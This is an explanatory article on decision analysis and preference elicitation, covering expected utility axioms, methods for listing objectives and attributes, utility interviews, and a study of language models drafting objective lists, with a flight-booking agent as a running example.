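# Preference elicitation in decision analysis and in specifying objectives for AI systems

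## The three stages of a decision analysis

Decision analysis is the discipline of making difficult choices formally. An analyst helps a person or organisation state what they want, what they could do and what they believe about the consequences, then works out which course of action best fits those statements. The field developed in American universities in the 1950s and 1960s from statistics, economics and operations research, which applies systematic analysis to military and industrial planning. *Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013) lists oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and defence among its most enduring areas of use. *Decision Analysis* (Keeney, 1982), an overview for outsiders, called it "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex for common sense alone.

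The decision maker is the person or group whose preferences should settle the choice, even if someone else carries it out. The alternatives are the courses of action open to the decision maker, and an outcome is what results from an alternative. A decision analysis has three stages. Elicitation means finding out what the decision maker wants by putting questions or choices to them. Formulation means stating the choice as a mathematical problem by specifying what can vary, what limits apply, what is uncertain, and which single formula, the objective function, an optimiser should maximise or minimise. Solving means finding the alternative that does best by that formula.

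### A flight to book

Suppose a traveller asks a software agent to book a flight. (Some consumer agents already make purchases for their users.) The agent finds three:

| Flight | Price | Journey time | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 16 hours | Non-refundable |
| B | $500 | 9 hours | Non-refundable |
| C | $560 | 8 hours | Refundable |

The traveller is the decision maker here, although the agent buys the ticket. Elicitation could go wrong if the agent asks whether the traveller would like a cheap flight, gets a yes, and assumes that a low fare is all the traveller wants. Formulation could go wrong even if the agent understands the traveller's wishes perfectly. It might write an objective function with terms for price and hours but none for the chance that the trip falls through, and so give no weight to C's refundable ticket. Even if the agent gets both the wishes and the objective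 function right, its search might stop after the first page of results, before it reaches B or C. Any of these mistakes can lead the agent to book flight A, and the booking alone does not show which one happened.

A bad trip also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Parnell and Bresnick distinguish a good decision, which is consistent with the decision maker's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties, from a good outcome, which may be luck. A traveller who sensibly buys B and then falls ill made a good decision, even though they lost $500.

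### Why analysts keep the jobs apart

The length of flight B is a fact that anyone can look up, but only the traveller can tell the agent how much they mind the seven extra hours on flight A. These two kinds of statement need different checks, and mixing them in an analysis makes both checks harder.

Probabilities belong on the factual side, even when they are one expert's judgment. In *Decision Analysis*, a personal history of the field, Howard Raiffa (2002) recalls that he and Robert Schlaifer collected such judgments around 1960 from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. They asked for ranges that should contain the true figure half the time, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time. The analysts could tell that the experts were overconfident once the true figures were known. No such comparison could show that a traveller's dislike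 of long journeys is too strong.

Separating the stages also lets people tie an objection to a specific part of the analysis. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The product brought in 70% of the company's revenue, and over 11 months the board had rejected every proposal to redesign it. Phillips drew a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each uncertain event, with 20 paths for the new design and 30 for the old one. The new design came out ahead. Board members then disputed particular probabilities and financial values, and the managing director's team tried the disputed figures in the model, so the board could see whether each one affected the result. Only three changes made together would have favoured the old design, and no member believed all three. The board approved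 the new product at that meeting. This is one case, told by the consultant the firm hired, and it doesn't show what the board would have done without the tree.

Errors of formulation are harder to spot, because rechecking the calculation doesn't reveal them. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, the American policy research institute, reviewing the methods behind its reports. He found that the analysts had fairly often paid too little attention to competing objectives, and so had specified the wrong function to optimise.

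Separating the stages also makes it possible to reuse someone's preferences when circumstances change, which matters more now that software does the optimising. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) asked people how they valued the overall results of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list. Earlier studies had often asked which of two patients should come first, which the paper argues confuses ends with means. An optimiser can reuse a utility function over such results when the supply of donors or clinical practice changes. Likewise, if the fare for flight B rises overnight, the agent can recompute without interviewing the traveller again.

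The stages overlap somewhat. Choosing to include hours of travel in the problem and leave out legroom is a value judgment, even though it happens during formulation. Some methods overlap the stages on purpose, as when AI developers train a reward model on human judgments and use its scores as the objective function.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. The notation x ≿ y means that the decision maker finds x at least as good as y, x ≻ y means that x is strictly better, and x ∼ y means that the two are equally good. A list of such comparisons ranks the flights, but the agent cannot learn from it how to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one.

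Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should average something other than money when they evaluate gambles, and suggested the logarithm of wealth. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, put the idea on a firmer footing in the 1940s, in their book on the theory of games. They worked with lotteries. A lottery L gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the probabilities adding up to one. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of the lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

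EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Why should anyone rank gambles by this average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was a theorem. In its usual modern form it starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, where pL + (1 − p)N means a chance p of playing lottery L and otherwise N:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both. The decision maker can always compare.
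- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. A good enough chance of the best makes up for the risk of the worst.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. If the traveller prefers B to A, then tossing a coin to decide whether to travel at all should not change which ticket to buy on heads.

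The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if they have never thought about a utility function.

With a finite number of outcomes, an analyst can construct the utility function in a few steps, and can follow the same steps when interviewing the decision maker. The analyst assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees a probability at which the decision maker is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. This probability is the utility of x, written u(x). If a lottery yields each outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, independence allows the analyst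 to replace each outcome with its matching gamble. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the lottery's expected utility. Of two such gambles, the decision maker prefers the one with the higher probability of the best outcome, and therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis, stated five axioms in a 1968 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His list states explicitly that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the same final chances, a condition that is only implicit in the notation of the four-axiom version. Howard called this the "no fun in gambling" axiom, and a person who enjoys the gambling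 itself violates it.

The 1 and the 0 in the construction were arbitrary, which is why utility is fixed only up to a positive linear change. Replacing u with v = au + b, where a is greater than zero, changes each lottery's expected utility from EU(L) to a·EU(L) + b, because the probabilities add up to one. The order of the lotteries therefore stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. In Howard's worked example, a cautious decision maker prefers a lottery with an average payoff of $36 and an expected utility of 0.51 to one with an average payoff of $38 and an expected utility of 0.44. The first expected utility is 16% larger than the second. Adding 10 to every utility changes them to 10.51 and 10.44, which are less than 1% apart, but doesn't change the preference. Statements such as "twice as much utility" are therefore meaningless. Ratios of differences in utility,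 however, stay the same, because b cancels and a divides out.

A curved transformation, however, can change choices between lotteries even if it keeps the order of the outcomes. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1, getting the middle one for certain is better than an even chance of the other two, because its expected utility is 0.6 rather than 0.5. Squaring the utilities lowers the value of the certain outcome to 0.36 and leaves the gamble at 0.5, so the gamble is now better. The squared utilities therefore describe a decision maker with different preferences.

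### What the axioms are for

Many people break these axioms, and whether that counts against the theory depends on what the theory is for. Edwards, Miles and von Winterfeldt (2007), in *Advances in Decision Analysis*, distinguish three aims. Normative theory sets out how a rational agent would choose, and expected utility is the leading example. Descriptive theory is meant to predict what people actually choose. One example is prospect theory, a model by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that captures many of the ways people depart from expected utility. Prescriptive work is meant to help real people choose better, using the normative models while allowing for the limits of human judgment. They describe decision analysis as "unabashedly normative in theory and thoroughly prescriptive in practice".

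They defend the axioms on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people who persistently violate them end up worse off. Suppose a traveller prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with a ticket for A, the traveller would pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for C, and pay again to get back to A, ending up with the original ticket and less money. This is a good argument against intransitive preferences that someone acts on repeatedly. It is a weaker argument for completeness, because a person who cannot say whether seven hours are worth $200 can decline every swap. Phillips, after more than fifty years of practice, reports that troubled decision makers often have preferences that are ill formed or absent. The theorem provides a utility function for people whose preferences already satisfy the axioms, but no method for forming those preferences.

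### How the division came about

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries the probabilities are given, but in most decisions they are not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. His central axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two gambles have the same consequence in some event, the preference between them should not depend on what that consequence is. For example, if a storm would ground both flight A and flight B, and the airline would then refund either fare, a traveller should choose between them by considering only days without a storm. Edwards and colleagues credit this principle with making it possible to separate the probabilities of events from the utilities of their consequences. The rule that facts and values can be assessed separately therefore depends on how sound the axiom is.

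Many statisticians resisted probabilities that measured only a person's judgment. Raiffa, who taught at Columbia in the 1950s, remembers being a "closet subjectivist" among hostile colleagues. Howard replied in 1968 that decisions about space programmes had come to depend on a single launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket, for which no record of repeated trials could exist.

Howard combined this decision theory with the modelling of complex systems and named the result decision analysis in 1966. Raiffa arrived at the same name independently. He had drawn so many decision trees for business students at Harvard that people called his work "decision-tree analysis", and after a few years they dropped the word "tree". In 1968 he published the first book titled *Decision Analysis*.

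None of these founders divided the work into exactly three stages of eliciting, formulating and solving. Raiffa's standard tree for statistical problems followed the order of events: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, learn the truth. Howard's 1968 article treats uncertainty, structure and preference as separate topics, but its procedure has three different phases. In the deterministic phase, the analyst builds a model without chance, which includes the decision maker's preference for having things sooner, and varies each input to see which ones matter. The probabilistic phase adds probabilities and the decision maker's attitude to risk. The informational phase measures the value of learning more before acting. Preferences therefore have no phase of their own. Keeney's overview starts from the features of a decision problem, including a perceived need to accomplish some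 objectives, several alternatives, and consequences that are uncertain and that people do not value equally.

The closest match to the three stages is the sequence in Howard's *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988): formulating, eliciting, evaluating and appraising. The three-stage version moves elicitation to the front and drops appraisal as a separate step. Parnell and Bresnick list ten steps, including several that the shorter lists omit, such as explaining the results and helping the organisation act on them. Putting elicitation first is useful when the objective might be wrongly specified, because it stops the analyst from assuming that the decision maker wants whatever a convenient formula measures. But the order cannot be strict. An analyst needs at least a rough idea of the alternatives to ask sensible questions, and Phillips usually builds a model's structure before filling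 in its numbers.

In practice, analysts repeat the stages several times. Howard drew the procedure as a cycle in which analysts use new information to revise the structure and the probabilities, then start the analysis again. Parnell and Bresnick also describe their own ten steps as iterative. When Phillips showed the managing director a draft of the manufacturer's tree, the director remembered that an earlier product launch had gone badly, and Phillips added uncertainty about the launch to the branch for the new design. Similarly, seeing in the list of flights that C is refundable may remind the traveller that the meeting at the other end is not yet certain, and the agent can then ask about it.

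## Listing what matters and choosing how to measure it

Before an analyst can assign utilities to outcomes, somebody has to decide which features of an outcome to describe. The axioms of utility theory don't determine that choice. Franco and Montibeller (2011) note that researchers have written extensively about the axioms of models with several objectives, but much less about how to structure such models.

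The decision maker first lists objectives, the things they want more or less of, such as a shorter journey. The analyst then needs a scale for measuring each objective, called an attribute, such as hours of travel.

### Values before alternatives

Keeney argues for value-focused thinking, in which people begin a decision by working out what they want, because options matter only as ways of getting it. People usually find some options first and then weigh the pros and cons, which Keeney calls alternative-focused thinking and considers backward. For example, a traveller comparing the fares and times of three flights may realise that a video call would do if they first ask what the trip should achieve.

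Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, gives a procedure for building the list:

1. Write down everything you hope to achieve. Most people think they have finished within 15 minutes, and they haven't.
2. Try to double the number of items.
3. Use prompts to find more. Imagine a good or a bad alternative and ask what makes it so. Go through likely consequences, goals, constraints, the organisation's mission statement, and general categories such as cost, health and the environment.
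4. For each item, ask why you care about it, what you mean by it, and whether it is part of something more general.

Each item then becomes a verb and an object, such as "shorten the journey". If several people's wishes count, they should make their lists separately before combining them, because people in a group tend to anchor on one another's ideas.

### How much people leave out

Experiments support asking people to double their list of objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 84 MBA students to imagine they were still choosing a business school, a decision they had all made fairly recently. Each student wrote down every objective that seemed relevant, on a page with 19 blank lines. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as geographic location and the availability of electives, and ticked the ones that mattered to them.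 Next they matched the ticked items to what they had written, judging for themselves whether two phrases meant the same thing. Finally, they ranked their ten most important objectives.

The 62 students who filled in the forms correctly wrote down an average of 7.4 objectives. They then ticked an average of 13.6, of which 6.0 matched something they had written and 7.6 did not. Many of the missing objectives were important, and 71% of the students had failed to think of at least one of their own top five.

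Perhaps students ranked their own ideas higher to look competent, or ranked the new ones higher because they had just noticed them. The second study therefore waited a week before asking for the rankings, when students were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. The third study dealt with a different worry, that people had simply rushed. It recruited students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, gave them a week to think, and sent a reminder partway through. The results barely changed:

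| | Business school | Business school, ranked a week later | Internship, with a week to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Relevant objectives, average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, on the student's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only afterwards | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Students who missed their top objective | 10% | 35% | No ranking |
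| Students who missed one of their top five | 71% | 79% | No ranking |

In the internship study, students rated the importance of objectives from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them. They gave an average of 7.4 to objectives they had thought of and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. A planted objective about mentoring other employees, which was not on the master list, got 2.9, so they weren't rating everything highly.

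The same pattern appeared at Seagate, a maker of disk drives. In 1995 Keeney began helping the company define the objectives of its new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%. This case is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group and did not each mark the items that mattered to them.

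These results are too weak to show that people forget half of their objectives. The master lists contained overlapping items, such as "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and someone who forgets one but remembers the other may lose very little. But the students also matched items generously, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. One paired "provides an enjoyable environment" with "helps me make good networking contacts". Bond and colleagues also did not test whether an incomplete list leads to a worse decision. Still, the findings are a reason not to build a model of someone's preferences only from the features they mention when asked, as a booking agent might after a single open question.

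### Getting a longer list

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the causes of these omissions. They asked students to list what mattered in choosing a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why they had missed it. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had focused on too few aspects, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough.

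The researchers also sorted the 2008 master lists into categories. In the first study, students had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.58 in the one they covered worst. If they had covered the categories evenly, the expected numbers would have been 1.84 and 1.36. This is weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it looks, because the researchers picked each student's best and worst categories after seeing the counts, so some of the gap would arise by chance.

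Three experiments then tested remedies. In the first, 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.25 objectives unaided. They added 4.5 more when given a second chance and headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". The second experiment, with 158 MBA students, offered help at the start. Headings raised the number of objectives listed from 9.2 to 12.7, but students still recognised 7.9 missed objectives afterwards, the same number as students without headings. Sample objectives seem to have made things worse, since students who saw four of them recognised 10.8 missed objectives. However, three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, so a more varied set might do less harm.

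The third experiment was the largest, with 295 students. They listed 6.39 internship objectives on average, and then each received one of six requests to add more. Every request except the simple review began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt.

| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
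| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Students rated the additions almost as important as their original objectives, with averages of 7.23 and 7.28. So a booking agent that asks "Anything else?" will probably learn little. It would do better to warn the traveller that most people leave out important things, ask for a specific number of additions, and only then show a checklist.

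### Separating ends from means

A longer list contains both fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake within the decision, and means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which helps prevent accidents and so helps avoid deaths and environmental damage. The fundamental objectives are to avoid deaths and to avoid environmental damage.

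*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) reproduces four questions from Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly's textbook for sorting the list of objectives. Two of them produce a network of causes and effects. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from the end back to other means. The other two produce a hierarchy of fundamental objectives. "What do you mean by that?" breaks a broad objective into parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part to the whole.

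Suppose the traveller has written "avoid changing planes". The agent asks why, and learns that a missed connection would make the traveller late for a meeting. Avoiding a change is therefore a means of arriving on time, and an earlier flight with a change might work just as well. The agent could keep asking why the meeting matters, and hear about a contract, then the firm's survival, then the traveller's happiness. These matter more than punctuality, but the choice of flight has little effect on them. The questions should stop at the last objective that the alternatives clearly affect.

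Someone has to ask people whether an objective is a means or an end for them, because the wording alone does not show it. Bond and colleagues point out that "increase my knowledge" is a means for someone who studies to earn a higher salary and an end for someone who enjoys learning.

Means objectives are useful for inventing alternatives, but they should not go into the final comparison. Bond and colleagues (2010) imagine a list of 30 objectives, of which 19 help create alternatives and only 5 enter the formal analysis. To shorten a list this much, the analyst merges duplicates, groups similar items, and removes means objectives and anything too minor to affect the choice.

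### Nine properties of a good set

Keeney proposed nine properties for checking the result. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, use them in this form:

- Essential: every objective is needed to determine which alternative is best.
- Controllable: the choice of alternative affects how well the decision maker does on it.
- Complete: the set includes everything that could reasonably affect the choice.
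- Measurable: a clear attribute can capture each objective.
- Operational: the analyst can obtain the information needed to score the alternatives.
- Decomposable: the decision maker can judge performance on one objective without knowing the performance on the others.
- Non-redundant: nothing counts twice.
- Concise: very similar objectives appear as one.
- Understandable: everyone concerned can follow the wording.

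If a set of objectives is incomplete, the analysis treats alternatives as equal when they differ in something that matters. An evacuation plan that endangers firefighters will look as good as a safer one if no objective covers the risk to rescuers. Leaving out refundability can change which flight comes out best for the traveller, as a calculation in the next section shows. A powerful optimiser may also sacrifice whatever the set omits.

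Redundant objectives give some consequences too much weight. Suppose the traveller cares only about the fare and travel time, and would pay $20 to save an hour. Adding $20 per hour of travel to each fare gives totals of $620 for flight A, $680 for B and $720 for C, so A is best. But suppose the agent lists both "shorten the journey" and "arrive rested", and scores each by hours of travel at $20 an hour. Every hour then costs $40, the totals become $940, $860 and $880, and the agent buys B. The mistake is easy to miss because each objective looks sensible on its own.

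Decomposability fails when the value of doing well on one objective depends on how well you do on another. Suppose a defence planner lists "reduce the likelihood of an attack on the power supply" and "reduce the damage from an attack". Cutting the annual likelihood from 10% to 5% saves $5 million a year on average if an attack would cost $100 million, but only $50,000 if it would cost $1 million. A formula that scores the two objectives separately and adds the scores gives the cut the same value in both cases. The usual remedy is to combine the objectives. Simon and Siebert describe a published set of energy objectives for the US Department of Defense that merges likelihood and damage into a single objective, vulnerability.

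### Lists written by language models

Simon and Siebert used the nine properties to test whether a language model could write the list of objectives. They chose six published papers in which decision analysts had developed objectives for an organisation or a policy, on subjects including building evacuation, cybersecurity and automated driving. For each subject they gave GPT-4o mini a one-sentence request and a detailed one that defined all nine properties and ruled out means objectives. They scored the 12 sets of objectives from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one author from each original paper reviewed the scores.

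The model scored well on properties of individual objectives, with a median of 6.25 for understandable and 5 for controllable, measurable and operational. It scored badly on most properties of the set as a whole, with medians of 3 for non-redundant, 2.75 for complete and for decomposable, and 2 for concise. The median for essential was also only 3. Most of the sets contained 20 objectives, many of which were means to other ends. For automated driving, the model proposed minimising response time, which is a means to safety, but left out speed and comfort. The defence energy sets were nearly complete, perhaps because the original analysts had taken their objectives from public documents that may also have been in the model's training data.

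Detailed instructions hardly helped. Of the 54 scores, 15 rose, ten of them by only half a point, and six fell. The overall effect, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.06. Cliff's delta is 0 when neither group of scores tends to be higher and 1 when every score in one group is higher than every score in the other.

They then tried two further techniques on the cybersecurity and pharmaceutical sets. Stepwise prompting, which gave the model nine ways to think of objectives, such as imagining an ideal alternative, produced a delta of 0.17 over the detailed prompt. Asking the model to revise its first list after an expert criticised it produced 0.23, and using both techniques produced 0.39. The combination cut each list to six objectives and raised the cybersecurity set's non-redundancy score from 2 to 5. Completeness rose only from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for pharmaceuticals.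 The techniques were therefore better at removing surplus objectives than at finding missing ones. The criticism also had to come from someone who already knew the method.

Keeney reviewed the two evacuation lists and wrote that both were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a quality decision analysis, because only fundamental objectives should enter the comparison. Keeney's praise fits the earlier experiments, in which people's main failing was forgetting objectives. A list of 20 plausible objectives that a model produces in seconds can serve as a master list, even if the model cannot distinguish ends from means.

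Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list of objectives before seeing the model's suggestions, to avoid anchoring on them, and then merge the two lists. The model can help improve the wording of individual objectives, but a person should remove overlaps and check the whole set. In their demonstration, which concerned defence energy, 9 human-written and 12 model-written objectives were reduced to 6. The human list was invented for the demonstration, so this example illustrates the method but does not test it.

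The press release for the study, INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), quotes the researchers as concluding that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model, although the researchers also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same faults. Gemini wrote shorter lists. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model would write, but the nine properties can still be used to test one.

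### Choosing attributes

Once the objectives are settled, each needs an attribute to measure it. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) recommend attributes that are unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. They also distinguish three types of attribute.

A natural attribute is a scale that people already use for the objective, such as dollars for cost. The analyst has to choose among natural attributes, and that choice can involve a value judgment. Counting deaths treats every death alike, while counting years of life lost gives more weight to the deaths of young people. Even "hours of travel" could mean time in the air or time from door to door, and only the second includes a long wait between flights.

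If no natural scale exists, the analyst can construct a scale by describing several levels in words. For comfort on a flight, level 0 might be a middle seat with little legroom, level 1 an aisle seat with little legroom, and level 2 an aisle seat with room to stretch. The descriptions should be precise enough that two people would assign the same seat to the same level. The numbers only label the levels, so the step from 0 to 1 may be worth far more to the traveller than the step from 1 to 2.

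A proxy attribute measures the objective indirectly. To help the traveller arrive in time for a meeting, the agent might compare airlines by the percentage of their flights that land on schedule. The figures are easy to find, but an airline can improve its record by publishing longer flight times, without getting anyone to a meeting sooner. Keeney gives the example of air pollution standards in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review). The people who draw up these standards usually focus on parts per million of various pollutants, but the people affected also care about health, visibility and jobs.

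Proxies also make it harder to ask about preferences. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) takes up an argument from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook that assessing a utility function over proxies is complex. To say what one percentage point of punctuality is worth, the traveller has to estimate how much it changes the chance of missing the meeting and judge how bad missing it would be. The answer combines a forecast with a preference, so nobody can check the forecast separately.

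Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006), in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, explore a method for decision makers who have to work with a ready-made list of attributes. The decision maker first identifies the objectives behind the attributes. One model then predicts performance on each objective from the attributes, and a separate model represents preferences over the objectives. The agent could use airline records to estimate the chance of arriving late, and ask the traveller only how bad it would be to miss the meeting.

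Whether to accept a proxy depends on the cost of measuring the objective directly and on whether the proxy tracks the objective across all the alternatives. Punctuality records are adequate for comparing two airlines that set their timetables the same way, but misleading if only one has padded its scheduled flight times.

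## Measuring attitudes to risk and trade-offs by interview

An analyst cannot calculate which alternative is best from the attributes of each outcome alone. The analyst also needs to know the decision maker's attitude to risk, meaning how much average gain they would give up to avoid uncertainty, and how they would trade one attribute against another, such as how many dollars saving an hour of travel is worth to them. Analysts learn both by interview, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

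### From three answers to a utility curve

Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, reviews about two dozen ways of measuring a person's utility function for a single attribute. The work usually has five steps, and analysts often go back and repeat some of them:

1. Prepare: settle the attribute and its scale, and explain the kind of question to come.
2. Establish general features of the preferences, such as whether more is always better. It is for money, but not for body temperature.
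3. Ask the decision maker to compare gambles.
4. Choose a curve that fits the answers.
5. Look for inconsistencies and resolve them with the decision maker.

Take the traveller's utility for gains between $0 and $1,000. More money is always better, so the second step is quick. In the third step the analyst asks for certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision maker finds exactly as good as the gamble. The analyst sets u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, and the traveller answers three questions:

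| 50-50 gamble | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Utility of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $1,000 | $500 | $400 | 0.5 |
| $400 or $1,000 | $700 | $650 | 0.75 |
| $0 or $400 | $200 | $170 | 0.25 |

The first gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, so $400 has a utility of 0.5. Using that value, the next two gambles give $650 a utility of 0.75 and $170 a utility of 0.25. Each answer is below the average payoff of its gamble, which means that the traveller is risk averse. On a graph of utility against money, the five points ($0, $170, $400, $650 and $1,000) lie on a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens.

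A common choice for the fourth step is the exponential curve:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−x/R)) / (1 − e^(−1000/R))

R is the risk tolerance, in dollars. The larger it is, the straighter the curve and the closer the person comes to judging gambles by their average payoff. R is roughly the largest amount for which the person would accept an even chance of winning that amount or losing half of it. The exponential curve implies a constant attitude to risk, so adding $100 to every prize adds exactly $100 to the certainty equivalent. Farquhar notes that in many of the models analysts fit, people become less risk averse as their wealth rises. A logarithmic curve can represent this.

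A risk tolerance of about $1,200 gives $400 a utility of 0.5. With that value fixed, the formula for the certainty equivalent of a 50-50 gamble between a and b is

CE = −R × ln(½e^(−a/R) + ½e^(−b/R))

It predicts about $663 for the second gamble and $183 for the third. The traveller said $650 and $170, both about $13 lower. Fitted separately, the three answers imply risk tolerances of about $1,200, $880 and $660, so the traveller is more cautious about the gambles with less at stake. Farquhar describes the same pattern in other interviews, where people seem too risk averse when the prizes are close together and much less so when they are far apart.

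For the fifth step, the analyst can ask about an even chance of $170 or $650. The traveller's earlier answers give these amounts utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the certainty equivalent should again be $400. The average payoff is $410, so the traveller would be giving up only $10 to avoid this gamble, despite having given up $30 to avoid the gamble on $0 or $400, which has a slightly narrower spread. If the traveller thinks about it and says $380, one of the earlier answers has to change, and the analyst asks which.

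### Asking for a probability or a prize

In every question of this kind, the interviewer presents two options with all the numbers fixed but one, and asks for the missing number. In the probability-equivalent method, the interviewer fixes the sure amount and asks for a probability, as in the construction of a utility function from the axioms. For example, the interviewer might ask what chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, is as good as $400 for certain. The answer is the utility of $400.

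Probability questions have the practical advantage that none depends on the answer to another, so the analyst can also ask them in any order. The certainty-equivalent interview was chained, because the first answer, $400, became a prize in the next two gambles. If the traveller's considered answer would have been $430, the utilities of $650 and $170 are wrong as well. But many people find it hard to judge probabilities.

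The trade-off method asks for a prize and leaves out sure amounts. The traveller compares an even chance of $200 or $100 with an even chance of some larger prize or $0, and says that the two are equally good when the larger prize is $320. The analyst then replaces the $200 with $320 and repeats the question, and the traveller says $450. In both comparisons the larger prize makes up for the same loss, getting $0 where the other gamble pays $100. Therefore:

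u(320) − u(200) = u(100) − u(0) = u(450) − u(320)

The steps from $200 to $320 and from $320 to $450 add equal utility, although the second is $10 larger. They remain equal even if the traveller treats a 50% chance as if it were 40%, because the distortion is the same in both comparisons. But each answer is used in the next question, so early mistakes carry forward here too.

### Equivalent questions, different answers

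If people maximised expected utility and made no mistakes, the choice of method would not matter. It matters a good deal. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, took 28 utility curves that earlier researchers had published and sorted them by method. Each curve covered results below and above some target:

| Method | Curves | Risk seeking below the target | Risk averse above the target |
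|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Probability equivalent | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Pooling all 28 curves would average two nearly opposite patterns. But the curves came from separate studies of different people, so something other than the method could explain the difference.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ruled out that explanation by asking the same people both kinds of question. Someone who valued an even chance of $1,000 at $400 would later have to say what chance of $1,000 was worth a sure $400. The consistent answer is 50%, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Other participants answered the two kinds of question in the opposite order. All four experiments found serious inconsistencies. Random error could produce some bias, but not the pattern they found.

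Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point. When the question fixes a sure $400, people start to think of the $400 as theirs. The gamble then offers a gain of $600 or a loss of $400. People ask for a better chance of winning because losses weigh more heavily on them than gains.

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, measured how much people's answers disagree when the same trade-off is presented in two ways. They questioned 65 economics students in five sessions, at least a week apart, about living with chronic health problems. In one session, the students considered living for 24 years with moderate pain and some difficulty walking. They then considered a gamble between 24 years in full health and death, and said what chance of full health would make the gamble equally good. The median answer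 was 0.68. In the next session, each student saw the gamble with their own probability and said how many years in the poor state would be equally good. Consistent students would have answered 24, but the median was 27. When the first question was about 13 years in the poor state, the median was 17, and when it was about 38 years, the median was 42.

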